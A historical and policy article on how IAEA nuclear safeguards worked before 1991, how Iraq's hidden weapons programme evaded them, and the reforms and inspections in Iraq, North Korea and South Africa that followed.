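# IAEA safeguards reform after Iraq: the Additional Protocol and information-driven verification

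## What nuclear inspectors checked before 1991

Nuclear safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to verify that states do not divert civil nuclear material and technology to weapons. Before 1991, safeguards worked like a financial audit. States reported what nuclear material they held, and IAEA inspectors visited agreed places to check that the reports were accurate. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while passing these checks, and the agency and its member states began to change the rules, which dated from the early 1970s.

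### The treaty and the agency

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the United Nations in 1953 as a body that would both promote atomic energy and oversee its use, and it was founded in 1957. A Director General heads its staff, the Secretariat. A Board of Governors, made up of member states, approves the rules, judges whether a state has broken them and can report a violation to the UN Security Council. In its first years the agency safeguarded only particular items, mostly reactors and their fuel. A state could lawfully keep other nuclear material outside inspection, as Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea explain in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020).

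The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made the inspectors' task much larger. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. They keep the right to civil nuclear energy, and every party agrees to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

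### From the mine to the bomb

A nuclear weapon needs a few kilograms of a material that is very hard to make. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that easily sustains a chain reaction. Mills concentrate the mined ore into a crude oxide called yellowcake. Conversion plants purify the yellowcake and turn it into a gas, and enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 in that gas, often by spinning it in centrifuges. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is called low-enriched, while uranium with 20% or more is called highly enriched, and the IAEA treats it as directly usable in a weapon.

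The other route uses a reactor, where uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and becomes plutonium. The plutonium remains in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Both routes end with converting the material to metal and shaping it into bomb components.

Because the material was the main hurdle, the diplomats who wrote the treaty's inspection rules built them around it. Nearly 50 states took part in the drafting committee, which met 82 times in 1970 and 1971. The committee produced the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It is the model for every comprehensive safeguards agreement, the contract that each non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT signs with the agency.

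### Declaring and counting

A state that brings such an agreement into force sends the agency an initial report of all its nuclear material subject to safeguards and describes the design of each nuclear plant. The agency uses the designs to mark out "material balance areas", zones in which all nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays can be measured. The state then reports each month's changes in stock within 30 days of the month's end, and sends a full balance after every physical stocktaking.

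Paragraph 28 of the model agreement sets the aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of its declared peaceful use. Inspectors needed numbers for both "significant" and "timely". The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount allows for losses in processing, so it differs from the critical mass. The timeliness goal is the period within which inspectors should detect the loss of that amount. It is based roughly on the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts.

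| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Separated highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year | 3–12 months |
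| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year | 3–12 months |

The top two rows show that, by the agency's own estimates, a state that removed plutonium metal just after an inspection could have shaped it into components within a month.

Inspectors look for losses by striking a balance. Take an invented plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It opens the year with 120 kg, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg, so its books should show 130 kg. At the year's end the operator measures everything on hand and finds 127.5 kg. The gap is the "material unaccounted for":

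(120 + 300 − 290) − 127.5 = 2.5 kg

At a site that handles only whole, countable objects such as fuel assemblies, this figure should be zero. Plants that process powders and liquids almost never reach zero, because every measurement has some error and material lodges in the equipment. A gap of 2.5 kg of plutonium is unremarkable if the standard error of the whole balance is 3 kg, but it needs an explanation if the standard error is half a kilogram.

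Accountancy therefore becomes less able to detect losses as plants grow. A plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year with an overall error of 1% has an uncertainty of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Carlson and colleagues describe special guidelines for reprocessing plants so large that accountancy alone could not reveal the loss of one significant quantity in a year.

An operator can also cheat. The glossary's examples include overstating shipments, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another site while inspectors are present. Seals and cameras make such tricks harder. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records what moved between visits.

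Inspectors first made "ad hoc" visits to check the initial report, then carried out routine inspections. On routine inspections they could go only to "strategic points", places the agency and the state had agreed in advance would be enough for measuring and watching the material and checking the seals. They gave 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere, although the agency could make some routine visits unannounced. The state could object to any inspector the agency proposed.

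The model agreement also limits routine inspection of a reactor to one sixth of a "man-year", or 50 inspector-days, a year. For a plant with plutonium, the annual limit is 30 × √E inspector-days or 450, whichever is larger, where E is the larger of the plant's inventory and yearly throughput in kilograms. A plant with 400 kg could receive up to 600 inspector-days. A site with no more than five kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. Under this kind of formula, inspectors go where states have declared the most material.

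### What the rules left out

The system seems to have worked within its limits. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, find no significant diversion under an NPT safeguards agreement and credit the strength of the accounting. It is hard to judge how much credit the accounting deserves, because states had little reason to falsify the accounts when there were several easier ways around them.

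Inspectors had routine access only to the strategic points. An inspector who came to count fuel in one building had no routine right to enter the building next door, and Iraq took advantage of this at its main nuclear research centre. Inspectors had no routine access to undeclared sites.

Full safeguards also began late in uranium processing. Under paragraph 34(c), they apply only when the material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Mining and ore processing fall outside these procedures, and a state has to report less pure material only when it imports or exports it. A country with its own mines could therefore accumulate yellowcake without telling the agency how much it had. If it sent some to a hidden conversion plant, inspectors had no record of the original stock that would let them detect the loss.

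States could also ask for exemptions. Paragraph 37 lets a state remove from safeguards up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, counted by a formula that discounts lower enrichments, and ten tonnes of natural uranium, which is exactly one significant quantity. One kilogram of plutonium is far too little for a bomb but plenty for laboratory work on how to make more. Safeguards also ended on waste once the agency judged that the nuclear material in it could not practicably be recovered.

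The agreement did not cover work without nuclear material, so this work went unreported. Engineers developing a centrifuge, for example, spend a long time making rotors and testing them mechanically before they put any uranium in. The agreement did not cover trade in the equipment either. The treaty forbids states to export specially designed nuclear equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless the material it processes will be under safeguards. Exporters presumed that a buyer inside the NPT would keep its promise to comply, which inspectors were supposed to be testing, and so saw no need to notify the agency.

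The last gap concerned new plants. The model agreement calls for design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, but it left the deadline to a more detailed document that the agency negotiated with each state. The deadline in that document was normally 180 days before the material came in. A government could build nearly all of an enrichment plant in secret without breaking the rules and, if someone found it, claim that it had always meant to declare the plant. The Board tightened this deadline in 1992. The agency also had the right to recheck designs once a plant was running, though according to Rosenthal and colleagues it rarely did.

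Some of these limits were sensible in 1970. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that the drafters needed an affordable system that focused on the most significant material, and that their choices became less suitable as enrichment and plutonium processing became cheaper and easier to obtain.

### Special inspections

On paper, the agency could get around these limits with a special inspection. Paragraph 73 allows one if the agency considers that the information available to it, including the state's own explanations, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". Such an inspection can go beyond the strategic points and, in principle, to places the state never declared.

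The procedure was slow and public. The agency first had to consult the state, and under paragraph 77 it could obtain the extra access only "in agreement with the State". If the state refused, the dispute could go to the Board or to arbitration. If the Board found the matter "essential and urgent", it could call on the state to act before the dispute was settled. If the state still refused, and the Board concluded that the agency could not verify that no diversion had taken place, the Board could report the case to the Security Council.

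Requesting a special inspection therefore meant telling a government, in front of other governments, that its account of its nuclear activities was inadequate. Rosenthal and colleagues write that people came to regard the power as confrontational, and thought a Director General should use it only with a compelling case for the Board. They count only one special inspection before the 1993 dispute with North Korea, and Romania had requested that one itself to clear up what an earlier government had done. A compelling case was also hard to make because it required evidence about a particular place, which inspectors were unlikely to find when they could visit only declared places.

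### Why inspectors looked only at declared material

The gaps came from the agency's practice rather than its mandate. Paragraph 2 of the model agreement gives the agency "the right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. Specialists call a declaration correct if what the state reported is accurate, and complete if the state left nothing out. The mandate covered both, but in daily practice inspectors dealt almost entirely with correctness. In a paper for its 1989 General Conference, the IAEA described its inspection goals as "mainly accountancy verification goals", meant to confirm that a facility's records were correct.

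The wording of the agency's annual statements had the same limit. In the statement for 1986, which Carlson and colleagues reproduce, the Secretariat concluded that safeguarded material had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. This conclusion covered only material already under safeguards, though a reader could easily take it as clearing the states concerned.

Officials had considered hidden plants, since the timeliness goals assume that a cheating state already has secret facilities ready to process whatever it diverts. But the agency expected to catch such a state when material went missing from a safeguarded plant or turned up there unexplained, which would not reveal a weapons programme that never used a declared plant. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, trace this approach to a habit of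 planning facility by facility to detect the loss of one significant quantity from a given plant. The habit was becoming more entrenched just before the Iraqi discovery. Larrimore, in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, recalls three years of work from 1987 on uniform inspection criteria for each type of facility, which the agency formalised in 1991.

Cost was one reason for not pursuing that possibility. Governments had written into the agreement that inspections should be "kept to the minimum" consistent with effectiveness, that inspectors should seek only the minimum necessary information, and that safeguards should not unduly interfere with industry. Resentment that the treaty treated nuclear and non-nuclear states differently probably added to the pressure to limit inspections. As early as 1967, Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear members opposed a draft provision that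 put safeguards only on states without the bomb, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

Sovereignty was another reason. Carlson and colleagues quote a view from the period that "a kind of international police organization with inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" was universally unacceptable and that nobody had proposed one. The agency also believed that inspectors could not detect any trace of a wholly separate programme with the methods they had then.

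That left the search for secret plants to national intelligence services. The agency expected a government that discovered one to report it, so that inspectors could follow up. But governments had no obligation to do so, and the agency was reluctant to accept outside information and did not systematically review even public sources. The arrangement failed in the year before the 1991 Gulf War, when several states were tracking and intercepting Iraq's secret purchases of centrifuge equipment but none gave the agency evidence of where in Iraq to look. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that these states may not have known where to look.

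## Iraq's hidden programme and how it was found in 1991

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium and design a bomb in other buildings there and at undeclared sites across the country. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers took part, at a cost of perhaps $5–10 billion over ten years. All three writers served as inspectors in Iraq in 1991.

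### From ore to weapon design

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha that was about to start up. Iraq's leaders then put most of their effort into enriching uranium. Albright (1997) reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that the head of the programme, the physicist Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, later told inspectors it could not have gone ahead without the attack. By Iraq's own account, in 1988 it formally decided to build a weapon and planned to have the first one by the summer of 1991.

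Some of the programme's uranium came from a fertiliser works at Al Qaim, near the Syrian border, which recovered more than 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate from phosphate ore. A plant at Al Jesira, near Mosul, converted concentrate into uranium dioxide and uranium tetrachloride. The tetrachloride was the feed for Iraq's main enrichment method, electromagnetic isotope separation.

This method uses the small difference in mass between the two isotopes. A machine turns the uranium into electrically charged atoms, accelerates them with a high voltage and sends the beam through a strong magnetic field, which bends its path into an arc. Heavier atoms swing wider. At the same charge and voltage, the radius of the arc grows with the square root of the mass:

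r(238) / r(235) = √(238/235) ≈ 1.006

On an arc with a radius of one metre, the radius used in several Iraqi machines, the paths of the two isotopes differ in radius by about 6 mm. Graphite pockets at the end of the arc catch the isotopes separately. Inspectors used an estimate of only one gram of highly enriched uranium per machine per day. At that rate, 70 machines would need roughly a year to make one significant quantity, and they would use an enormous amount of electricity.

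American engineers had used such machines to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and the United States later abandoned the method and declassified much of the technology. The method suited Iraq because the science was in the open literature, the main equipment was not on export control lists, and Iraqi engineers could build the prototypes themselves. Iraq also had cheap electricity to spare.

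A Yugoslav firm built the first production plant at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, with a main hall for 70 separators. Eight were running when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and workers were assembling 17 more. Davis and Kay calculate that the finished plant could have made 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Iraq gave a lower figure in comments that the United Nations circulated, about 12 kg of uranium-235 a year, contained in 102 kg of uranium enriched to 12%. It declared that Tarmiya had actually produced some 600 grams at an average enrichment of 4%, and less than a gram of anything above 10%. Albright thinks Tarmiya could not have produced its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium before 1992, or 1993 if it used only natural uranium. Iraqi builders were meanwhile finishing a copy of the plant at Ash Sharqat, in the north, but it had no separators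 yet.

A separate group at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, worked on centrifuges with extensive help from German experts. It aimed for 1,000 machines producing 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year but was still a few years from that goal. A factory at Al Furat was to make the machines. According to a United Nations document on the fourth inspection, it could have made 600 a year with equipment Iraq already had. Weapon designers were to work at Al Atheer, where Iraq was building a centre for high explosives, metallurgy and bomb components. They were developing an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material.

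Staff at Tuwaitha also made a little plutonium. They produced fuel in secret, irradiated it in the Soviet-built reactor that inspectors visited, and extracted the plutonium in shielded cells. They obtained more from fuel that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards, bringing the total to five or six grams.

Another plan came to light only in 1995. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's leaders ordered engineers to extract the highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and build a bomb within six months. According to the inspectors' inventory, that fuel had contained about 39 kg of uranium-235 when new, well over one significant quantity. The work was months behind schedule when allied bombing stopped it. Safeguards existed to catch this kind of diversion, but inspectors visited only twice a year, so the engineers might have had months before anyone counted the fuel.

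### The gaps that hid it

The rest of the programme mostly avoided the declared material, and each part fell within one of the gaps in the rules. The table draws mainly on the review by Rosenthal and colleagues. Its last column shows what Iraq's safeguards agreement required by January 1991.

| Part of the programme | Gap that hid it | Did Iraq have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium conversion and enrichment experiments at Tuwaitha | Inspectors had routine access only to agreed points in declared facilities | Yes, so Iraq broke the agreement |
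| Plutonium from secretly made fuel at Tuwaitha | Same limit on access; grams were far below the inspection goals | Yes, so Iraq broke the agreement |
| Research with exempted material at Tuwaitha | Exemption for small quantities | The IAEA had approved the exemption |
| Ore concentrate from Al Qaim | Full safeguards began at a later stage of processing | No |
| Al Jesira conversion plant | Undeclared site, using concentrate that inspectors had no record of | Yes, so Iraq broke the agreement |
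| Tarmiya separation plant | Undeclared site | Yes, so Iraq broke the agreement |
| Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer | Design information was due only 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Not yet |
| Workshops for magnets, power supplies and centrifuge rotors | The work involved no nuclear material | No |
| Imported centrifuge parts, power supplies and conversion equipment | Exporters did not have to notify the IAEA | No |

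Iraq's promise under the NPT not to make nuclear weapons covered Ash Sharqat, but if inspectors had come across the site in 1990, they would have had to prove what the empty building was for.

Accounts disagree about whether Iraq declared its imported uranium. Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq properly declared the concentrate it bought from Niger and Portugal. Thorne describes nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported, some of it from those two countries and Brazil. In May 1991 inspectors verified 204 tonnes of uranium in concentrate that Iraq listed as already under safeguards, so at least part of its stock had been declared.

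### Magnets in the desert

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire and required Iraq to declare all its nuclear-weapons-usable material and related plants. The IAEA was to inspect what Iraq declared and any other site chosen by a new UN Special Commission, which received intelligence from member states. Inspectors had the right to enter any facility and stop all traffic in or out, but Iraqi security forces controlled the territory, and the teams had to negotiate for access while the Security Council put pressure on Iraq from New York.

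On 18 April Iraq said that it had nothing to declare. After the IAEA questioned this, Iraq listed the material already under safeguards, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the concentrate plant at Al Qaim. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, shows that the list omitted Al Jesira, both separation plants, the centrifuge sites, Al Atheer and all the supporting factories.

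Before the first inspection team left Vienna in May, member states told it about suspect places within Tuwaitha and advised it to look for centrifuges at Tarmiya. At Tuwaitha, the team found that Iraqi workers had stripped the bombed buildings, wrecked them further and covered the traces with rubble from elsewhere. Iraqi staff did show the team the safeguarded reactor fuel, some of which they had buried in farmland during the bombing.

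The information on Tarmiya identified the right site but the wrong enrichment method. Inspectors ruled out a centrifuge plant but found more than a hundred identical one-megawatt power units feeding a single large building. Iraq said that it was a transformer factory, which did not explain why it needed so much power. The team photographed the site and left without learning what the power was for.

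Answers came over the next few weeks, mostly from outside the agency. An Iraqi defector said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left. American veterans of the wartime separation project then studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya.

In June the second team looked for the discs, which were magnet parts. Member states had tracked the equipment to a military camp at Abu Ghraib. Guards refused the inspectors entry on 23 June, and when the team got in three days later, the camp was empty. On 28 June the team arrived without warning at another camp, near Falluja. While guards kept the team at the gate, inspectors who had climbed a water tower saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove round the camp, caught up with the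 convoy and photographed the magnets, and Iraqi security men fired at the inspectors.

The inspectors' observations supported the photographs. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), its report on the first two missions, explains how they reasoned from electricity, cooling and chemistry. One building at Tuwaitha had a 7.4-megawatt supply, far more than its stated use required, and Iraqi workers had levelled it after the first visit. At a nearby workshop, which Iraqi officials described first as a truck garage and then as a machine shop, inspectors found a strongly magnetised crane. At Tarmiya the main hall stood next to chemical plants suited to preparing and recovering uranium. The team correctly identified the process but wrongly concluded that Tarmiya had never operated.

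On 7 July, under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq admitted that it had a large enrichment programme. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on 18 July and reported it to the Security Council, the first time it had reported a breach of a safeguards agreement there. The chronology in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) lists a further report, on the secret plutonium work, which the Director General sent to the Board in August.

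Iraq was also where the IAEA first used swipe sampling, which involves wiping surfaces and analysing single particles from the dust. Only national intelligence services had done this before. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who directed the agency's Iraq office, gives the technique much of the credit for uncovering the programme. Swipe sampling probably contributed more to confirming the enrichment work than to the first breakthrough, since the IAEA was still waiting for results on 11 July, four days after Iraq's admission.

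### The captured documents

Iraq still denied that it had tried to build a weapon. The sixth team, 45 people led by Kay, went to Baghdad in September to find the programme's records. Member states had directed the team to two buildings in the city centre, one of them across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months.

On 23 September, the team found reports on implosion calculations and experiments with explosives in the first building. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back by force, kept them for about six hours and, as they later said, removed those of the weapons group. The next day the team found personnel and purchasing records in the second building. Iraqi guards then held the inspectors in the car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand over the papers. The team left with tens of thousands of pages. One progress report described work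 on an initiator, the device that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction.

The fourth inspection team had already visited Al Atheer, which Iraq called a materials research centre. The papers tied it to the weapons programme. The seventh team returned with weapons experts in October, and Iraq admitted the site's purpose on the 21st.

Almost every breakthrough, then, began with a location that another government supplied. The inspectors had the technical judgement to recognise an unfamiliar process and the persistence to come back with evidence. They probably would not have found the trucks or the archive alone. They might have worked out Tarmiya's purpose from its power supply, but only after being sent there.

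### What other governments knew before the war

According to Rosenthal and colleagues, at least one state suspected Tarmiya before the Gulf War, besides those tracking Iraq's centrifuge purchases. It did not tell the IAEA, and Davis and Kay believe the agency's leaders would probably have rejected such information. Politics may also have played a part. The two inspectors mention that the United States had leaned towards Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War.

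Governments, though, had failed to understand much of what mattered. Analysts and independent experts had dismissed electromagnetic separation as obsolete and overlooked how far modern computers and controls could improve it. Iraq's purchases looked ordinary. Its state electricity company ordered the iron cores for the magnets from a European foundry as rough castings, and Iraqi workshops finished them. During the war, American planners thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. They learned its importance by accident, when a plane diverted from another mission bombed the main building and hundreds of Iraqis rushed to carry equipment out.

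Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have acted on the suspicion about Tarmiya in 1990, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. Baute is more hopeful about what analysts could have done with the many public sources of the late 1980s, together with information from governments and a fuller declaration from Iraq. Such analysis would have made the agency more suspicious, but inspectors would still have needed to get inside the site. A special inspection began with consultations, which would have given Iraq time to hide evidence. At Abu Ghraib, three days were enough for Iraq to empty a camp, even though the Security Council backed the inspectors. Tarmiya's wiring would have been harder to hide than trucks, but a team looking for centrifuges might well have accepted Iraq's story about transformers.

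### What Blix told the Board

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, concluded that inspectors could not find hidden plants by studying a state's declarations. He told the Board and the Security Council that the agency had to use all available information, including what governments knew about suspect locations. This reversed the agency's earlier aversion to using intelligence. Blix also wanted inspectors to have the right to visit such locations and the Security Council to support them when a state refused. By October 1991 the Board had begun to discuss special inspections at places that states had never declared.

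## Reforms made under existing powers, 1991 to 1995

The new legal powers Blix wanted would take years to negotiate, so the Secretariat began with those already in safeguards agreements. Between late 1991 and early 1993 it sent the Board proposals on special inspections, the designs of new plants and trade in nuclear goods. The Board accepted the proposals on inspections and designs with modest changes but cut most of the trade plan.

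### Special inspections and early notice of new plants

In November 1991 the Secretariat asked the Board to recognise that special inspections could take place at undeclared sites. It argued that the evidence to justify such an inspection could come from scientific journals, export records or information "collected by Member States through national means", which meant intelligence. Blix also planned a small unit under his own direction to assess such information continuously.

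On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, including at hidden sites, but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues cannot tell whether governors expected few violations or wanted to keep the power as a last resort. The decision did not mention intelligence, because governors disagreed about it, and so left open how inspectors might learn where a hidden site was. Germany's representative objected that Blix had the authority, and even the responsibility, to use all information whatever its source.

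The second reform concerned Code 3.1, the clause in each state's detailed arrangements that set the 180-day deadline for design information. In practice, states sent the information between 180 and 30 days before nuclear material arrived. By then, builders had already enclosed much of what inspectors needed to check.

Under modified Code 3.1, a state informs the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant, authorises construction or decides to modify an existing one. At this stage it gives the plant's purpose, capacity and location. It completes one questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts and a second, describing the plant as built, at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The Board also confirmed that inspectors could recheck a design throughout a plant's life, including after it closed.

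Several governments found the first draft impractical. Germany, Canada and others said it was hard to know so early which details would matter. India and Zaire thought the earliest information was trivial and expensive to collect, and Bulgaria pointed out that foreign designers might have to consent. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested supplying the information in stages, and the Secretariat rewrote the proposal that way.

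The new rule would have required Iraq to report its unfinished plant at Ash Sharqat before work began. But the Board could only call on states to adopt the rule, and each state's arrangements had to be amended separately. Richard Hooper, a senior safeguards official, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that most states had accepted the rule by then. Iran later disputed whether a state could reverse its acceptance.

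### The plan to track nuclear trade

The trade plan of January 1992 would have closed several of the gaps Iraq had used. States with comprehensive agreements would report all imports and exports of nuclear material, how much ore concentrate they produced and where they kept it. They would also report specialised equipment they bought, sold, made or already owned. The agency would compare exporters' reports with importers' to find shipments that only one side had reported. Inspectors would then check that imported equipment had reached the declared plant and was still in use there.

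Much of the opposition to these checks came from countries with large nuclear industries. After an informal briefing on 5 February, Blix asked the Board to postpone the question of verification and to extend reporting to all states, including those with nuclear weapons. Canada welcomed the change, citing cost and doubts about effectiveness. The United States, Russia and China also doubted that the checks would do much more than add expense, and Japan objected that reporting equipment would require significant changes to its laws. France supported checking equipment during routine inspections, without trying to cover everything. Blix asked governors what price they would pay for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small.

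Developing countries had a different complaint. The United States wanted to base the equipment list on one used by exporters' groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls. Mexico objected that this would let a few exporting countries set the rules and would ignore importers' interests.

The Secretariat revised the plan twice, as Rosenthal and colleagues describe:

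| Part of the plan | January 1992 | May 1992 | Agreed, February 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports and imports of nuclear material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Production of ore concentrate | Yes | No | No |
| Exports of listed equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imports of listed equipment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Domestic production and stocks of equipment | Yes | No | No |
| Physical checks | Routine | Only to resolve inconsistencies | No new access rights |

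Reporting was voluntary. China, Mexico and Algeria disliked even the name "universal reporting system", and the Board replaced "system" with "scheme". The Board adopted the suppliers' list "for reasons of convenience only" and kept the power to approve changes to it.

By 1997, 52 states had joined the reporting scheme and had sent 298 reports on exports of equipment and non-nuclear materials. The reports gave the agency some knowledge of what countries were buying, but without import reports it could not cross-check the equipment exports. The list also covered only items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, so it would have missed the rough iron castings that Iraq ordered for its magnets. Governments also could not report smuggled centrifuge parts that they did not know about.

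### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. By then it had operated significant nuclear plants without inspection. Its initial report included a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a large reprocessing plant. North Korean officials said they had removed only a few dozen damaged fuel elements from the reactor and reprocessed them in a single campaign, obtaining less than 100 grams of plutonium, about one eightieth of a significant quantity.

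Inspectors began checking this account in mid-1992 by sampling the plutonium and wiping dust from the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which operators had handled it. Plutonium changes in measurable ways after separation, and analysts concluded from the samples that it had been separated in several campaigns. The declaration was therefore probably false, but the agency still did not know how much plutonium was missing from it.

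American officials suspected that North Korea had unloaded a large part of the reactor's fuel in 1989, perhaps the whole core, and reprocessed it. They gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures near the reprocessing plant. The structures looked like radioactive waste stores that someone had tried to disguise. Waste from reprocessing would help show how much plutonium the plant had produced, so the agency asked to visit. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to the plant.

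In early 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, which North Korea also rejected. The Secretariat then showed the American images to the Board, which Rosenthal and colleagues describe as "stunned to silence". The governors had been unable to agree on a sentence about intelligence a year earlier, but they now accepted intelligence as part of the evidence and, for the first time, used their power to demand a special inspection without delay. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

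The Council called on North Korea to comply, without success. In June 1994 North Korea left the IAEA. Later that year, in the Agreed Framework with the United States, it agreed to freeze its main nuclear plants under the agency's supervision. Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of safeguards, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that the agency still could not verify North Korea's initial report.

The inspectors had considerable success in detection, finding evidence of a false declaration within about a year under an ordinary safeguards agreement. But they had an advantage they had lacked in Iraq, because the suspect activities had taken place at declared plants or right beside them. Samples wiped from glove boxes at Yongbyon would have revealed little about a separate site elsewhere in the country. The special inspection never took place, so the inspectors never saw the waste, although requesting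 it did produce a clear refusal that the Board could report.

Some diplomats thought the agency had made too much of the evidence. Kamal Bakshi, India's ambassador in Vienna, told a safeguards symposium that there were suspicions and inconsistencies but nothing proven (IAEA, 1994). He was right that nobody had found a hidden stock of plutonium, but the Board did not need proof of diversion to go to the Security Council. It needed only to find that the agency could not verify that no diversion had occurred.

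### South Africa opens its records

Inspectors faced a similar accounting problem in South Africa. The country joined the NPT in July 1991 after years of running enrichment plants outside safeguards, including one that made highly enriched uranium. Within days of its safeguards agreement in September, the IAEA's General Conference of member states asked Blix to verify that South Africa's declared inventory was complete.

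Inspectors in South Africa needed to know how much nuclear material the plants had made since they started operating, and whether all of it was accounted for. They could not establish this just by measuring what was in the stores. South African officials gave them historical accounting and operating records, and let them take environmental samples and visit any location they considered necessary, including closed plants.

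South Africa did not mention in its initial report that it had once built nuclear weapons, and arguably it did not have to, since it had dismantled them before joining the treaty. Inspectors nevertheless investigated two suspicious sites. One was a nuclear test shaft at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. The other was an abandoned building just outside the security fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site, which had housed experiments with nuclear chain reactions.

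In March 1993 South Africa announced that it had made and dismantled six nuclear weapons, and it invited the agency to examine the whole programme. Inspectors brought in weapons experts and interviewed former managers and workers. They found that the pilot enrichment plant's total output of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what they had learned about the programme. By 1995 the agency had concluded that the declared inventory was complete and that the weapons programme had ended.

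Accounts differ on how much the inspectors contributed to the disclosure. Rosenthal and colleagues write that pressure to explain the two sites and some discrepancies in the inventory contributed to it. Bruno Pellaud, who headed safeguards at the time, wrote in the IAEA *Bulletin* that the announcement came "unexpectedly", after a team had found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete. The inspectors may have had strong suspicions without expecting a confession. South Africa had returned the uranium from the bombs to its declared stock, so its material accounts could be in order while its weapons history was still secret.

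South Africa differed from North Korea mostly in the access it gave inspectors. In both countries inspectors had to reconstruct years of past production, but in South Africa they could follow up almost any question that arose. The case showed that inspectors could investigate in practice whether a state's declaration was complete. It is much weaker evidence of what they could establish against a government determined to hide a plant.

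### Programme 93+2

During these inspections, Blix asked the agency's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts, to rethink the system. In April 1993 the group recommended environmental sampling and much wider use of public information, trade reports and information from governments. It also suggested borrowing from the new Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules for inspecting suspect sites include ways to protect unrelated secrets.

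Germany worried that the agency would look like an "international police force", and India feared that its inspectors would become "police on the prowl". Spain rejected any large increase in the agency's budget, which governments had held roughly flat for about a decade while the amount of material under safeguards grew. Developing countries feared that the agency would pay for the reforms by cutting its technical assistance to them.

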